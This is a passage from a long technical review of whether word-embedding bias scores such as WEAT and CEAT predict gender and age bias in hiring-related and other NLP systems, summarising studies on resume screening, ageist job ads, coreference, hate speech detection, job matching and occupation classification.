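An analyst who averages per-word bias scores over each resume and compares the averages with callbacks will get one slope for everyone. In He and Kang's MBA data, women and men have slopes with opposite signs. On the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, each feminine word adds 0.54 for women and subtracts 0.39 for men. If both groups vary equally in how many feminine words they use, the slope for all applicants together is roughly

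0.30 × 0.54 − 0.70 × 0.39 = −0.11

Feminine words improve women's chances, but an analyst who ignored gender would conclude that such words slightly reduce an applicant's chances.

The combined slope also depends on the share of applicants who are women. It would be zero at 42% and positive at 60%. The measured effect of feminine wording could therefore change sign from one year to the next even if admissions staff applied the same standards.

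The remedy in a regression is to include an interaction, which lets the slope differ by gender:

log-odds of a callback = a + b × F + c × W + d × (F × W)

Here F is the number of feminine words, and W is 1 for women and 0 for men. The slope is b for men and b + d for women. He and Kang estimate b at about −0.39 and d at about 0.92. An analyst could use an embedding-based score for F, but would also need each applicant's gender and outcome, which an audit of the embedding alone doesn't provide.

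Even with the interaction, a single scale from male to female can't distinguish a woman who uses fewer feminine words from one who uses more masculine words. He and Kang found evidence of a penalty only for using fewer feminine words. The network that Parasurama and colleagues used has the same limitation, since it gives each resume a single probability. Scoring femaleness and maleness separately, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did for Indian job ads, would be better for resumes.

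### Ageist job ads and callbacks

The best evidence that embedding scores can predict employers' decisions comes from research on age. In *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?*, Burn, Button and colleagues (2022) compared the wording of 11,420 US job ads with the callbacks that fictitious applicants received. Each employer received three applications, one from a person aged about 30 and two from people aged about 50 or 65. Burn and colleagues counted an outcome as discrimination if only the younger applicant got a callback, which happened in 11% of comparisons. Only the older applicant got a callback in 7%, both did in 6%, and neither did in 76%.

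To score the ads, they collected stereotypes of older workers from industrial psychology research, keeping those that at least two studies had confirmed. After merging opposites such as "warm" and "negative" personality, they had 14, including physical ability, memory, carefulness and technology. They trained word2vec on all of English Wikipedia and split each ad into three-word phrases, leaving out words like "the" and "and". They added the embeddings of the three words to get an embedding for each phrase, then scored the phrase by its cosine similarity to each stereotype.

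An ad's score for a stereotype is the 95th percentile of its phrases' scores. An average would have hidden the few relevant phrases among many routine ones, while the maximum would have depended on a single phrase. Burn and colleagues defined the stereotypes and the scoring before they checked which ads were associated with discrimination, so they couldn't choose phrases to fit the results.

Employers hiring janitors discriminated against 50-year-old men in 9.6% of comparisons. The rate was 3.8 percentage points (40%) higher when the ad's score for physical ability was one standard deviation higher. It was 4.2 points lower when the ad had a higher score for carefulness, which people tend to attribute to older workers. Results that go in both directions are more convincing than a general finding that some ads are worse than others.

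Still, the results are patchy. Burn and colleagues estimated the effects of 14 stereotypes in ten groups defined by age, gender and occupation, or 140 effects. Chance alone would make about seven of them significant at the 5% level, and they found 16. They count 13 of the 16 as consistent with the psychology literature, but at least two of those would almost certainly have counted as consistent whichever direction the effect went, because the literature contains opposite stereotypes about older workers' personality and productivity. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the results for women remained significant, but many of the strongest results for men remained at least marginally significant.

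The scores can also reflect the wrong sense of a word. In the embedding trained on Wikipedia, "memory" is close to "cpu" and "hearing" is close to "testifying". Burn and colleagues therefore trained another embedding on about 65,500 pages linked to topics such as ageing and employment, where the nearest words to "hearing" included "deaf" and "tinnitus". Most estimates changed little. Searching the ads for the stereotypes' exact words worked much less well, because "careful" appeared in only 35 ads and "memory" in 31. So the embedding was useful for finding related phrases, though some of them are puzzling, such as "fast paced fun", which scored about one standard deviation above the average for physical ability.

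If an ad's wording deters real older applicants, the employer has fewer of them to reject and can treat the remaining ones more equally. This might weaken the link between wording and discrimination. Burn and colleagues argue that the effect makes their estimates too low. If they are right, a null result for a stereotype is weaker evidence against such a link than it seems.

### What made the age score work, and whether it would work for gender

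Burn and colleagues' scores were much more closely connected to the outcome than a general WEAT score is. They came from text that the employers whose decisions the experiment measured had written for the same vacancies, and the stereotypes concerned abilities that matter at work. Using 14 scores also meant that carefulness and physical ability could have effects in opposite directions, some of which would have cancelled out on a single scale from young to old.

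These scores, like those Chaturvedi and colleagues learned from Indian job ads, may also predict the outcome because they reflect what the job involves. A janitor's ad that mentions heavy lifting scores high on physical ability whether or not the employer is prejudiced. The distinction hardly matters to an enforcement agency deciding which firms to investigate. In a follow-up, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment in which they post job ads and randomly add ageist wording to some of them. The experiment can show how the wording affects people who read the ads, but it can't show whether employers who choose such wording are more likely to discriminate, because the researchers wrote the ads themselves.

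A similar pattern exists for gender. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a field experiment by Yavorsky in which men were 44% more likely than equally qualified women to get callbacks for jobs such as manufacturing and janitorial work. When ads for male-dominated working-class jobs stressed masculine attributes such as physical strength or mechanical aptitude, men's callback rate was 10% and women's was 5%. Women had the advantage in female-dominated jobs, and The Society Pages reports that their advantage was larger when ads stressed friendliness or communication skills. The experiment is good evidence that the content of job ads can predict gender gaps in callbacks, but it doesn't show that an embedding would have picked out the same ads.

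Gender gaps in callbacks are harder to predict than age gaps in one respect, because their direction varies. Older applicants got fewer callbacks than younger ones in every occupation that Burn and colleagues studied, so a score had to predict only the size of the gap. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, combined 57 hiring experiments and found that being a woman raised the callback rate by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the estimates from individual experiments included 9.9 points in women's favour and 6.3 against them. A gender score therefore has to predict who benefits as well as by how much, and the gender composition of the occupation is an obvious alternative predictor.

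Employers can also penalize some applicants within each gender even when the average gap between men and women is zero. Yavorsky found no discrimination against women in male-dominated middle-class jobs. Many IT jobs fit that description, but women with masculine resumes got fewer callbacks from technology firms.

The age result helps even less in choosing between two screening systems. Burn and colleagues scored all the ads with the same embedding, so the differences that predicted discrimination were differences between employers. An embedding with strong age stereotypes might have been better for finding those employers, since it would detect more of the phrases that express a stereotype. To find out whether such an embedding would do more harm inside a hiring system, researchers would have to change only the embedding.

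## Experiments that vary embedding bias and measure system behaviour

Researchers can test whether a biased embedding makes a system biased by changing the embedding while keeping everything else the same. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this with hundreds of trained models that either identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. None of the models dealt with hiring. They found no correlation between WEAT and the systems' bias that held across all the experiments. Katô and Miyao then repeated the English experiments with different word lists and found correlations of up to 0.91 for pronouns, but little or no correlation for hate speech.

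### How the experiments work

Each experiment starts with an embedding trained on ordinary text (Wikipedia for the pronoun task, tweets for hate speech). The researchers compute its WEAT score, train a system on top of it, and measure how differently that system performs for women and men. Then they raise or lower the embedding's bias, train a new system, and measure again. Each version gives one point on a scatterplot, with the WEAT score on one axis and the system's performance gap on the other.

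Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the bias in two ways. First, they edited the training text. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. They removed less than 5% of the text so that the amount of training data stayed about the same. Second, they adjusted a finished embedding with Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. To lower the bias, they used it to move "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper".

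They avoided the simpler method of deleting the gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most words with the same neighbours. Deletion might therefore lower the WEAT score without changing the system's behaviour. A lack of correlation would then have been stronger evidence of a flaw in the debiasing method than of a flaw in the score.

### Pronouns and hate speech

The pronoun task is called coreference resolution. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the system should link "he" to the physician, and it should do equally well if "he" becomes "she". The test sentences come from WinoBias, a dataset covering 40 occupations. In half the sentences, the pronoun's gender is the more common one for that person's job in US employment statistics, and in the other half it is the opposite. Some sentences, like the one above, require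 general knowledge to identify the right person. In others, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", the grammar is enough, because "him" can't refer to the secretary.

The bias measure is the system's performance on the stereotypical sentences minus its performance on the reversed ones. Performance can mean precision (the share of the system's links that are right), recall (the share of the right links that it finds) or F1, which combines them:

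F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 links to find and the system proposes 75, of which 60 are right, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.69.

In the hate speech task, the system labels each tweet as hateful or not. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled ten thousand English test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither, then compared the system's precision and recall on tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women. A system with low recall on tweets targeting women misses more abuse of them, and one with low precision censors more harmless tweets about them. In Spanish, they tested for bias concerning women and migrants.

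The pronoun task showed the clearest link, a moderate positive correlation, but only with word2vec. The correlation was not significant with fastText, which builds each word's embedding partly from fragments of its spelling. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that the fragments were the reason, because moving the embedding for "child" also moves the one for "childish", which makes the effects of an adjustment hard to predict.

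For English hate speech, the scatterplots showed no overall relationship. The recall results combined a moderate positive correlation among embeddings adjusted with Attract-Repel and a moderate negative one among embeddings trained on edited text. The Spanish gender experiments had one moderate negative correlation and no positive ones. A negative correlation means that the system's gap tended to grow as the WEAT score fell, so an engineer who lowered the score could have made the system's bias worse.

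Even the unmodified embeddings gave inconsistent results. The English detector built on fastText was 10 percentage points more precise for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise for men. Both detectors had the same task and the same kind of training text, so the choice of algorithm alone reversed the gap.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and WEAT is difficult to translate. In the existing Spanish word lists for science and art, nearly all the nouns, such as "ciencia" and "novela", were grammatically feminine. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to be closer together in an embedding, so scores based on these lists partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, like "científico"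 and "científica". Anyone scoring resumes in Spanish would face the same problem.

### Matching the word lists to the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought WinoBias matched their WEAT lists about as closely as possible, since both involve careers. Katô and Miyao disagree. One of the lists compares maths with the arts, which are school subjects, while the WinoBias sentences are about doctors and secretaries. A system's tendency to link "she" to a secretary need not depend on how close "she" is to "poetry". The mismatch was worse for hate speech, where the relevant association is between each gender and hateful language.

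They therefore took the words from the tasks themselves. For pronouns, they used the stereotypically male and female occupations in WinoBias, with "he", "him", "she" and "her" as the gender words. For hate speech, they looked for the words most typical of hateful tweets, of harmless ones, and of tweets targeting each group. They ranked candidates by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for the hateful list is

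PMI = log₂(word's frequency in hateful tweets / word's frequency in all tweets)

A word scores 2 if it is four times as frequent in hateful tweets as in tweets overall. The researchers dropped words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets and chose the final lists by hand from the top 40 candidates.

Katô and Miyao used 45 embeddings for each comparison, more than twice as many as the earlier study. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

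| Task and algorithm | WEAT with matched lists | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Pronouns, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech (gender), word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech (gender), fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The pronoun correlations with matched lists are as high for fastText as for word2vec, so spelling fragments don't prevent a score from working.

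The difference between the two columns supports only limited conclusions, because Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. They used the matched lists both to compute WEAT and to decide which words to move when they raised or lowered the bias. In the matched pronoun experiment, they moved job words closer to or further from gender words, measured that movement with WEAT, and tested the system on sentences containing the same jobs and pronouns. In the standard experiment, they moved words related to careers, maths, science, family and art. Computing both scores on the same 45 embeddings would give a cleaner comparison. The result shows that a WEAT score can track a system's bias when someone has deliberately varied exactly the association it measures. It is less clear whether the score could rank embeddings that differ in many other ways, as those of competing vendors would.

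An auditor also can't use a high correlation to set a passing WEAT score. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 on the pronoun test, probably partly because the system learns some bias from its own training data. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) note in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* that the usual training text for this task has more male than female pronouns and more often refers to men by their profession. Removing a stereotype from the embedding doesn't remove it from that text. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT, even in the setting where WEAT did best.

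### Why hate speech stayed hard to predict

Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT predicts a system's bias when the task depends on the same word pairs that the score compares. The pronoun system has to choose which of two occupations goes with "she", and WEAT measures how close those occupations are to "she". A hate speech detector has to classify a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, for instance if its author is quoting an insult to object to it. The closeness of two words is therefore only one of many influences on the result. Katô and Miyao acknowledge that they haven't shown this to be the reason, and two tasks would hardly be enough to show it.

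The hate speech correlations may still partly reflect a real effect. If an embedding associates men with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about men. It would catch more of the real abuse, raising recall, but also flag more harmless tweets, lowering precision, so F1 would hardly change. With the matched lists, the correlations had the predicted signs under both algorithms (0.33 and 0.21 for recall, −0.11 and −0.14 for precision). So did those in the equivalent experiments on race, which compared white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. But the largest of these correlations, 0.33, explains about 11% of the variation in the rankings, which is too little for choosing between systems.

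### Models that read words in context

All these experiments used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa compute a word's embedding from the sentence around it each time it appears, so different senses of a word no longer share one embedding. One adaptation of WEAT to these models, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), averages over many real sentences containing each word.

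In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 published models without altering their bias. For gender, the correlations between CEAT and four measures of bias in toxicity detection, hate speech detection and text generation ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. When the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 40 toxic and non-toxic words, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

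The details weaken the case for matching. If matching were enough, the correlation should have improved most on the toxicity detection test, because the 40 words came from its dataset. On that test, the gender correlation rose only from −0.12 to 0.04. The jump to 0.91 was on a different task, which used text prompts from Wikipedia and for which at most 12 of the 19 models were suitable. For race, the correlation with toxicity in generated text stayed at 0.41.

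Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so bias may not have varied enough among them to reveal a correlation. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to find out whether any link exists. But a company has to choose among the models on offer, and a score that works only across artificially altered versions of one embedding wouldn't help it much.

Contextual models also introduce a new source of inconsistency, because a word has to be placed in a sentence to get an embedding. Researchers often use templates that are meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the ___." *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) found that bias scores from some of these templates correlated weakly or even negatively with scores from others. Scores didn't agree closely even between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same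 words. The results were more consistent when the researchers used the embedding of the word itself instead of one representing the whole sentence.

Delobelle and colleagues then compared several bias scores with three measures of system bias across five models. They found no general link, but one WEAT variant was strongly correlated with bias in a system that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. This task resembles resume screening more than the pronoun and hate speech tasks do. The correlation was negative, which Delobelle and colleagues say is expected because the biography measure rises with bias, but a WEAT effect size normally rises with bias too. With only five models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.88 in magnitude to be statistically significant by the standard test.

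### Measuring how easily a classifier can find gender

Orgad and colleagues debiased the system's training data instead of the embedding, then checked which score changed as a result. They compared CEAT with compression, which measures how easily a classifier can work out gender from the model's internal representations. Suppose recording the genders of 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits. If a classifier's predictions reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. Compression is higher when the classifier learns to recognise gender from fewer examples.

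They trained many versions of RoBERTa for the pronoun task and for predicting occupations from biographies. The table shows the R² between each score and the system's gender gap. For biographies, the gap is the correlation between women's share of an occupation and how much more often the system correctly predicts that occupation for women than for men.

| System | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
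| Pronouns (F1 gap) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The same, after retraining the final layer | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Compression predicted the gap much better than CEAT did on the pronoun task. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this may be because they computed compression on the task's own data, while CEAT used general text. But matching the data to the task wasn't enough, because they also computed compression on the biographies, and there it barely predicted the gap.

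The experiment in the last row is especially relevant to hiring. One debiasing method, dropping training examples until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, lowered the biography system's gap from 0.76 to 0.32. Orgad and colleagues then froze the language model and used the original unbalanced data to retrain only the final layer, which predicts an occupation from the model's representations. The gap rose to 0.70, although any score computed from the language model alone would have stayed the same, as it did for the four invented screeners that shared one embedding.

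Compression was a partial warning sign here. It was 3.57 in the balanced model, not much below the 4.12 of the model without debiasing, so gender was still easy to find. A third model, trained on biographies without names and gendered words, had a compression of 1.70 and a gap of 0.71 after retraining. The gap was about the same as in the balanced model, so the third model was no fairer on this measure even though it contained much less readable gender information.

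### Do the results hold for newer language models?

Most current systems give a language model written instructions, called a prompt, without training it further. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier null results don't apply to this setting. They tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias sentences. They first measured which occupation each model rated as the more probable referent of a pronoun, then asked it the same thing as a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two measures of gender bias correlated at 0.94 or more within every model.

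The two measures are about as similar as they can be, since both use the same sentences and the same pair of possible answers. The result supports the idea that scores work when the task depends on the same words. But it compares occupations within a model, whereas a buyer needs to compare models, and the order of the models by published average bias changed with prompting. Llama 3 8B had the largest average bias before prompting, at 36.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, its bias was 25.7%, lower than Falcon's 27.1% and Mistral's 29.2%. Llama 3 70B had the smallest bias both times.

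Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, also got good results by using the same text for both measurements. Their score is based on how likely a model is to continue a prompt with one word compared with a set of alternatives. For 399 words, the score correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings Mistral-7B-Instruct gave them. Most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, so this is only indirect evidence about gender bias.

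Tasks that involve longer texts remain harder to predict. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) computed a gender direction in four language models and swapped the first names in biographies. The models were often more likely to predict female-dominated occupations when they represented the name as more feminine. But the correlation was limited, and the researchers conclude that it is still hard to detect bias reliably using these representations.

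Reducing stereotypes inside a model can make its decisions fairer. *The Birth of Bias* found that changing the bias of the input embeddings in an older kind of language model also changed the bias of its output. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three newer models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who struggles to repay loans. When the models then made predictions from datasets on income, employment and credit, gender gaps shrank in most settings. So the associations can affect outcomes, but these results don't show that a bias score reliably predicts how any one system will behave.

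The most direct recent test of such a forecast concerns social class. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models how strongly they associated Chilean surnames with prestigious universities and schools. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the surname. The correlation between the strength of the association and the advantage that elite surnames received was 0.20 across the models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair.

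Both parts used the same surnames, but each applicant's profile also contained four kinds of legitimate evidence. The probability Gemini 3.6 Flash gave to high status was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored the two groups of applicants practically the same. The main test's instructions specified how to weight the evidence, which left little room for a surname to matter, and an employer's instructions may be vaguer. Eight models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

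A model's gender stereotyping can also differ from the gender gap in its decisions. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six models designed to make quick decisions inside software. One test asked a question about two people without giving enough information to answer it, so the right answer was "unknown". Another asked for yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and visas, changing only the person's gender. The model d1 chose the person who fit the stereotype in 72% of cases where it named anyone, but showed no significant gender gap in its decisions. Jev, from TypeSafe, never named anyone in the first test but slightly favoured women in the second. The other four models also favoured women, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average.

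### Which side resume screening falls on

None of these experiments varied the bias of an embedding and measured how a resume screener treated real applicants. Any classification of screening is therefore an inference from the tasks that researchers have tested, and most of the evidence supports grouping it with hate speech detection rather than pronoun resolution.

A resume screener rates a document of several hundred words, and its rating depends on skills, employers, dates and qualifications as well as anything that suggests gender. Resumes seldom contain "he" or "she". Parasurama and Sedoc found that the words that do reveal an applicant's gender often name a college or club and match the gender direction poorly. The screener also learns its weights from past decisions, which can create a gap that no embedding score would show. The biography experiments share several of these features,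 and in them even compression, computed on the biographies themselves, had an R² of only 0.05.

Some tools may be closer to the pronoun task. For example, a search tool might rank short profiles that include first names by how similar their embeddings are to a job title. The distance between "engineer" and "Emily" could then affect the ranking directly, and a WEAT using the tool's own job titles and its users' names might predict which jobs have the largest gaps. Such a score should work better when the profiles contain less other text.

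Researchers could settle the question by repeating Katô and Miyao's experiment with a resume screener in place of the pronoun system. They would draw the word lists from job ads and resumes, build a screener on each of several dozen altered embeddings, and compare how often each screener rejects qualified women and qualified men. They should also include some unaltered embeddings from different developers, since employers would be choosing among those.

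## Recruitment systems built on text embeddings

Researchers have tested systems that do part of a recruiter's job by recommending vacancies, working out someone's occupation from a biography, or ranking candidates for an opening. Most of these systems use text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers.

### How a matcher scores a resume

A matcher computes one embedding for a vacancy and one for each resume, then ranks the resumes by their cosine similarity to the vacancy. It can also rank vacancies for a job seeker. Older matchers average the embeddings of a text's words, while newer ones use a language model to produce a single embedding of the whole text. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe ranking by embedding similarity as the core of modern matching systems.

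In an invented example, each embedding again has two numbers, the first for gender association (positive for male) and the second for software content. A vacancy whose wording leans male has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and one with neutral wording has (0, 1).

| Resume | Embedding | Similarity to male-leaning vacancy | Similarity to neutral vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
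| Ben | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Carl | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Ana and Ben have the same software content, so they tie for the neutral vacancy. For the male-leaning vacancy, Ben is far ahead of Ana, and Carl is ahead of both, though he has the least software content. The resumes and their word scores are the same in both columns.

For a matcher, the vacancy's embedding replaces the screener's weights in the earlier formula for the hiring gap. This should make the gap easier to forecast than that of a screener trained on past decisions, because an auditor can measure the gender associations of both the vacancy and the resumes. Multiplying these associations gives the part of the gap along the gender direction. Word scores still don't measure the rest, which comes from differences in content between women's and men's resumes.

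Small changes in similarity scores can matter because employers act on the ranking. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, demonstrated their audit on 100 invented candidates for five vacancies. Adding details that suggested gender, age or another protected characteristic changed the similarity scores by less than the audit's tolerance. However, the measures of ranking quality and of how far candidates moved in the ranking both gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral resumes, so the added details did not cause all of the instability.

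### Jobs recommended to women and men

Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that gender information in a representation affects recommendations, in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*. They used 12 million vacancies and about 900,000 anonymised resumes from the Dutch company DPG Recruitment, and inferred each job seeker's gender from the first name before removing the name. They trained word2vec on the vacancies and represented each resume and vacancy by the average of its words' embeddings. To compare pay, they matched each of 10,000 resumes to the nearest of 23,501 vacancies with a stated salary.

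Women's resumes matched jobs paying an average of €25.28 an hour, compared with €26.09 for men's. Rus and colleagues put the difference at €1,680 a year and then tried two ways to reduce it.

The first was to replace gendered words with neutral ones, such as "she" and "he" with "they", and train word2vec again. The second was adversarial debiasing, which trains three neural networks together. A generator turns the 300 numbers in a text's embedding into 300 new ones. From the new numbers, a classifier predicts which of 21 industries the job seeker is interested in, and an adversary predicts the job seeker's gender. The classifier and the adversary each learn to do their own task better, while the generator learns to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. In effect, it tries to minimise

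classifier's error − adversary's error

If a change to the embeddings raises the classifier's error by 0.02 and the adversary's by 0.05, the generator keeps the change. After training, Rus and colleagues ran the resumes and vacancies through the generator and matched them again.

| | Original | Gendered words replaced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's mean hourly pay | €25.28 | €25.19 | €27.06 |
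| Men's mean hourly pay | €26.09 | €26.14 | €27.15 |
| Gap in means | €0.81 | €0.95 | €0.09 |
| Gap in medians | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |
| Annual gap | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| AUROC for predicting gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Share of industry interests found | 37% | 38% | 21% |

The remaining gap in means was not statistically significant. With about 5,000 resumes per group, though, the margin of error on a single run is about €0.39 an hour, so a gap half the original size could still exist. The gap in medians grew, which suggests that the method mostly changed who matched the best-paid jobs.

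After debiasing, the classifier found only 21% of the industry interests people had stated, down from 37%, which suggests that the quality of its predictions fell. Rus and colleagues emphasise that its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 90% to 89%. But each person is interested in only a few of the 21 industries, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "no" will usually be right.

A matcher that recommended vacancies at random would also close the pay gap. The adversarial matcher wasn't random, but a job seeker's industry made less difference to the pay of the recommended job after debiasing. The average pay of jobs recommended to women ranged from €21.69 to €29.90 across industries before debiasing and from €24.39 to €30.66 afterwards. Rus and colleagues had no data on whether the recommended jobs suited the job seekers.

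It's also unclear how much of the original gap was bias. Secretarial and administrative work interested 38% of the women but about 10% of the men, and a matcher that takes people's interests into account will recommend different jobs to the two groups. Still, there were large pay gaps between the jobs recommended to women and men with the same interest. In law, women's recommended jobs paid €3.90 an hour less than men's, and debiasing cut this to €0.19. In education, women's recommended jobs paid €1.39 an hour more than men's before debiasing and €1.41 less afterwards.

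Rus and colleagues didn't compute a per-word bias score. Their closest approach to a word-level fix, replacing gendered words, didn't reduce the pay gap, perhaps because anonymised resumes contain few such words. The adversarial method could change anything in the embedding that helped to reveal gender, including the effects of words with neutral bias scores, but gender was still fairly easy to predict, at an AUROC of 0.82. The result suggests that gender information, or something closely tied to it, affects which jobs a matcher recommends, but it doesn't show that matchers using embeddings with higher word-level bias scores recommend worse-paid jobs to women.

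### Recognising women surgeons

Research on occupation labels offers a more direct test of word-level debiasing. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) began this research with 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers removed each biography's opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. A recruiter searching the web for surgeons would need software that can do this.

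The simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would therefore start with a pool even more male than the profession.

The classifiers were better at recognising women, relative to men, in occupations where women's share was larger. The correlation between women's share and this gender gap was 0.86 for a classifier that averaged word embeddings, and 0.71 after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. Words like "husband" and "mother" remained, and another classifier could predict a subject's gender from the edited biography with up to 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

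Because of this pattern, occupation scores might predict recognition gaps. Caliskan and colleagues found that the scores of occupation names correlated with women's share at 0.90. If that correlation and the 0.86 between women's share and the recognition gaps both held for the same occupations, the scores and the gaps would have to correlate at 0.55 or more. A recruiter could then use word scores to identify occupations of concern within one system, though women's share would probably work just as well.

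In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested whether lowering the scores makes a classifier fairer. They used the same biographies and the method that Bolukbasi had helped develop. The recognition gap in the table is the average size of the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labels correctly.

| GloVe embedding | Recognition gap | Accuracy in predicting gender |
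|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 0.070 | 68% |
| Debiased, gendered words left alone | 0.119 | 88% |
| Debiased, including gendered words | 0.069 | 66% |

The standard debiasing method, which leaves words like "he" and "she" unchanged, made the gap nearly a third larger. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that their small, irregular gender associations partly obscure the clear signal from the pronouns. Removing those associations makes the pronouns stand out, so the classifier can use gender more easily.

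The version in the last row removes the gender direction from every word and also gives pairs such as "he" and "she" the same embedding. Merging the pairs alone gave half of the benefit, reducing the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from every word without merging the pairs gave a gap of 0.103, larger than with no debiasing. Prost and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, removing the gender direction alone produced no clear improvement, though an auditor who saw every gender-direction score fall to zero would have expected one.

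### How much of the bias comes from pretraining

Developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained language model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether gender bias in a pretrained model carries over into the fine-tuned one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations in the biographies, with pronouns removed.

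The bias score for an occupation measures how much more probability the model assigns to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after subtracting the model's general tendency to favour one pronoun. The outcome is the share of women whom the fine-tuned model recognises divided by the share of men it recognises. Across the 28 occupations, the score and the outcome correlated at 0.43, an R² of about 0.18.

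Most of this correlation disappeared when Steed and colleagues controlled for women's share of the biographies in each occupation. A 10% increase in women's share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the outcome ratio. Lowering the bias score by 0.3, about as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what carry-over would produce. The US pay regressions followed a similar pattern.

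Steed and colleagues also changed the pretrained model directly by adding random noise to its word embeddings, removing different amounts of gender bias from them, and, in one version, replacing all the pretrained weights with random numbers. These changes greatly altered the bias scores but hardly affected the fine-tuned models' gaps. After debiasing, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even the version with random weights, which had learned no stereotypes from pretraining, developed nearly the same pattern of gaps, so it must have learned them from the biographies.

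Steed and colleagues tried to fix the biographies instead, by balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation. They report little effect, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after balancing. But a correlation can't show whether the gaps shrank, because it would be 1 even if every gap halved. Balancing did shrink the gap in experiments by Orgad and colleagues, at least until they retrained the final layer.

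These findings apply to systems that an employer trains on labelled examples. Stereotypes in a pretrained model may matter more when a matcher uses the model as is to compare texts, because there is no fine-tuning data to outweigh them.

### Nine embedding models compared

A buyer choosing between embedding models needs to know whether those that encode more gender information produce worse results for women. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) gives the figures needed to check this for nine models but doesn't calculate the correlation.

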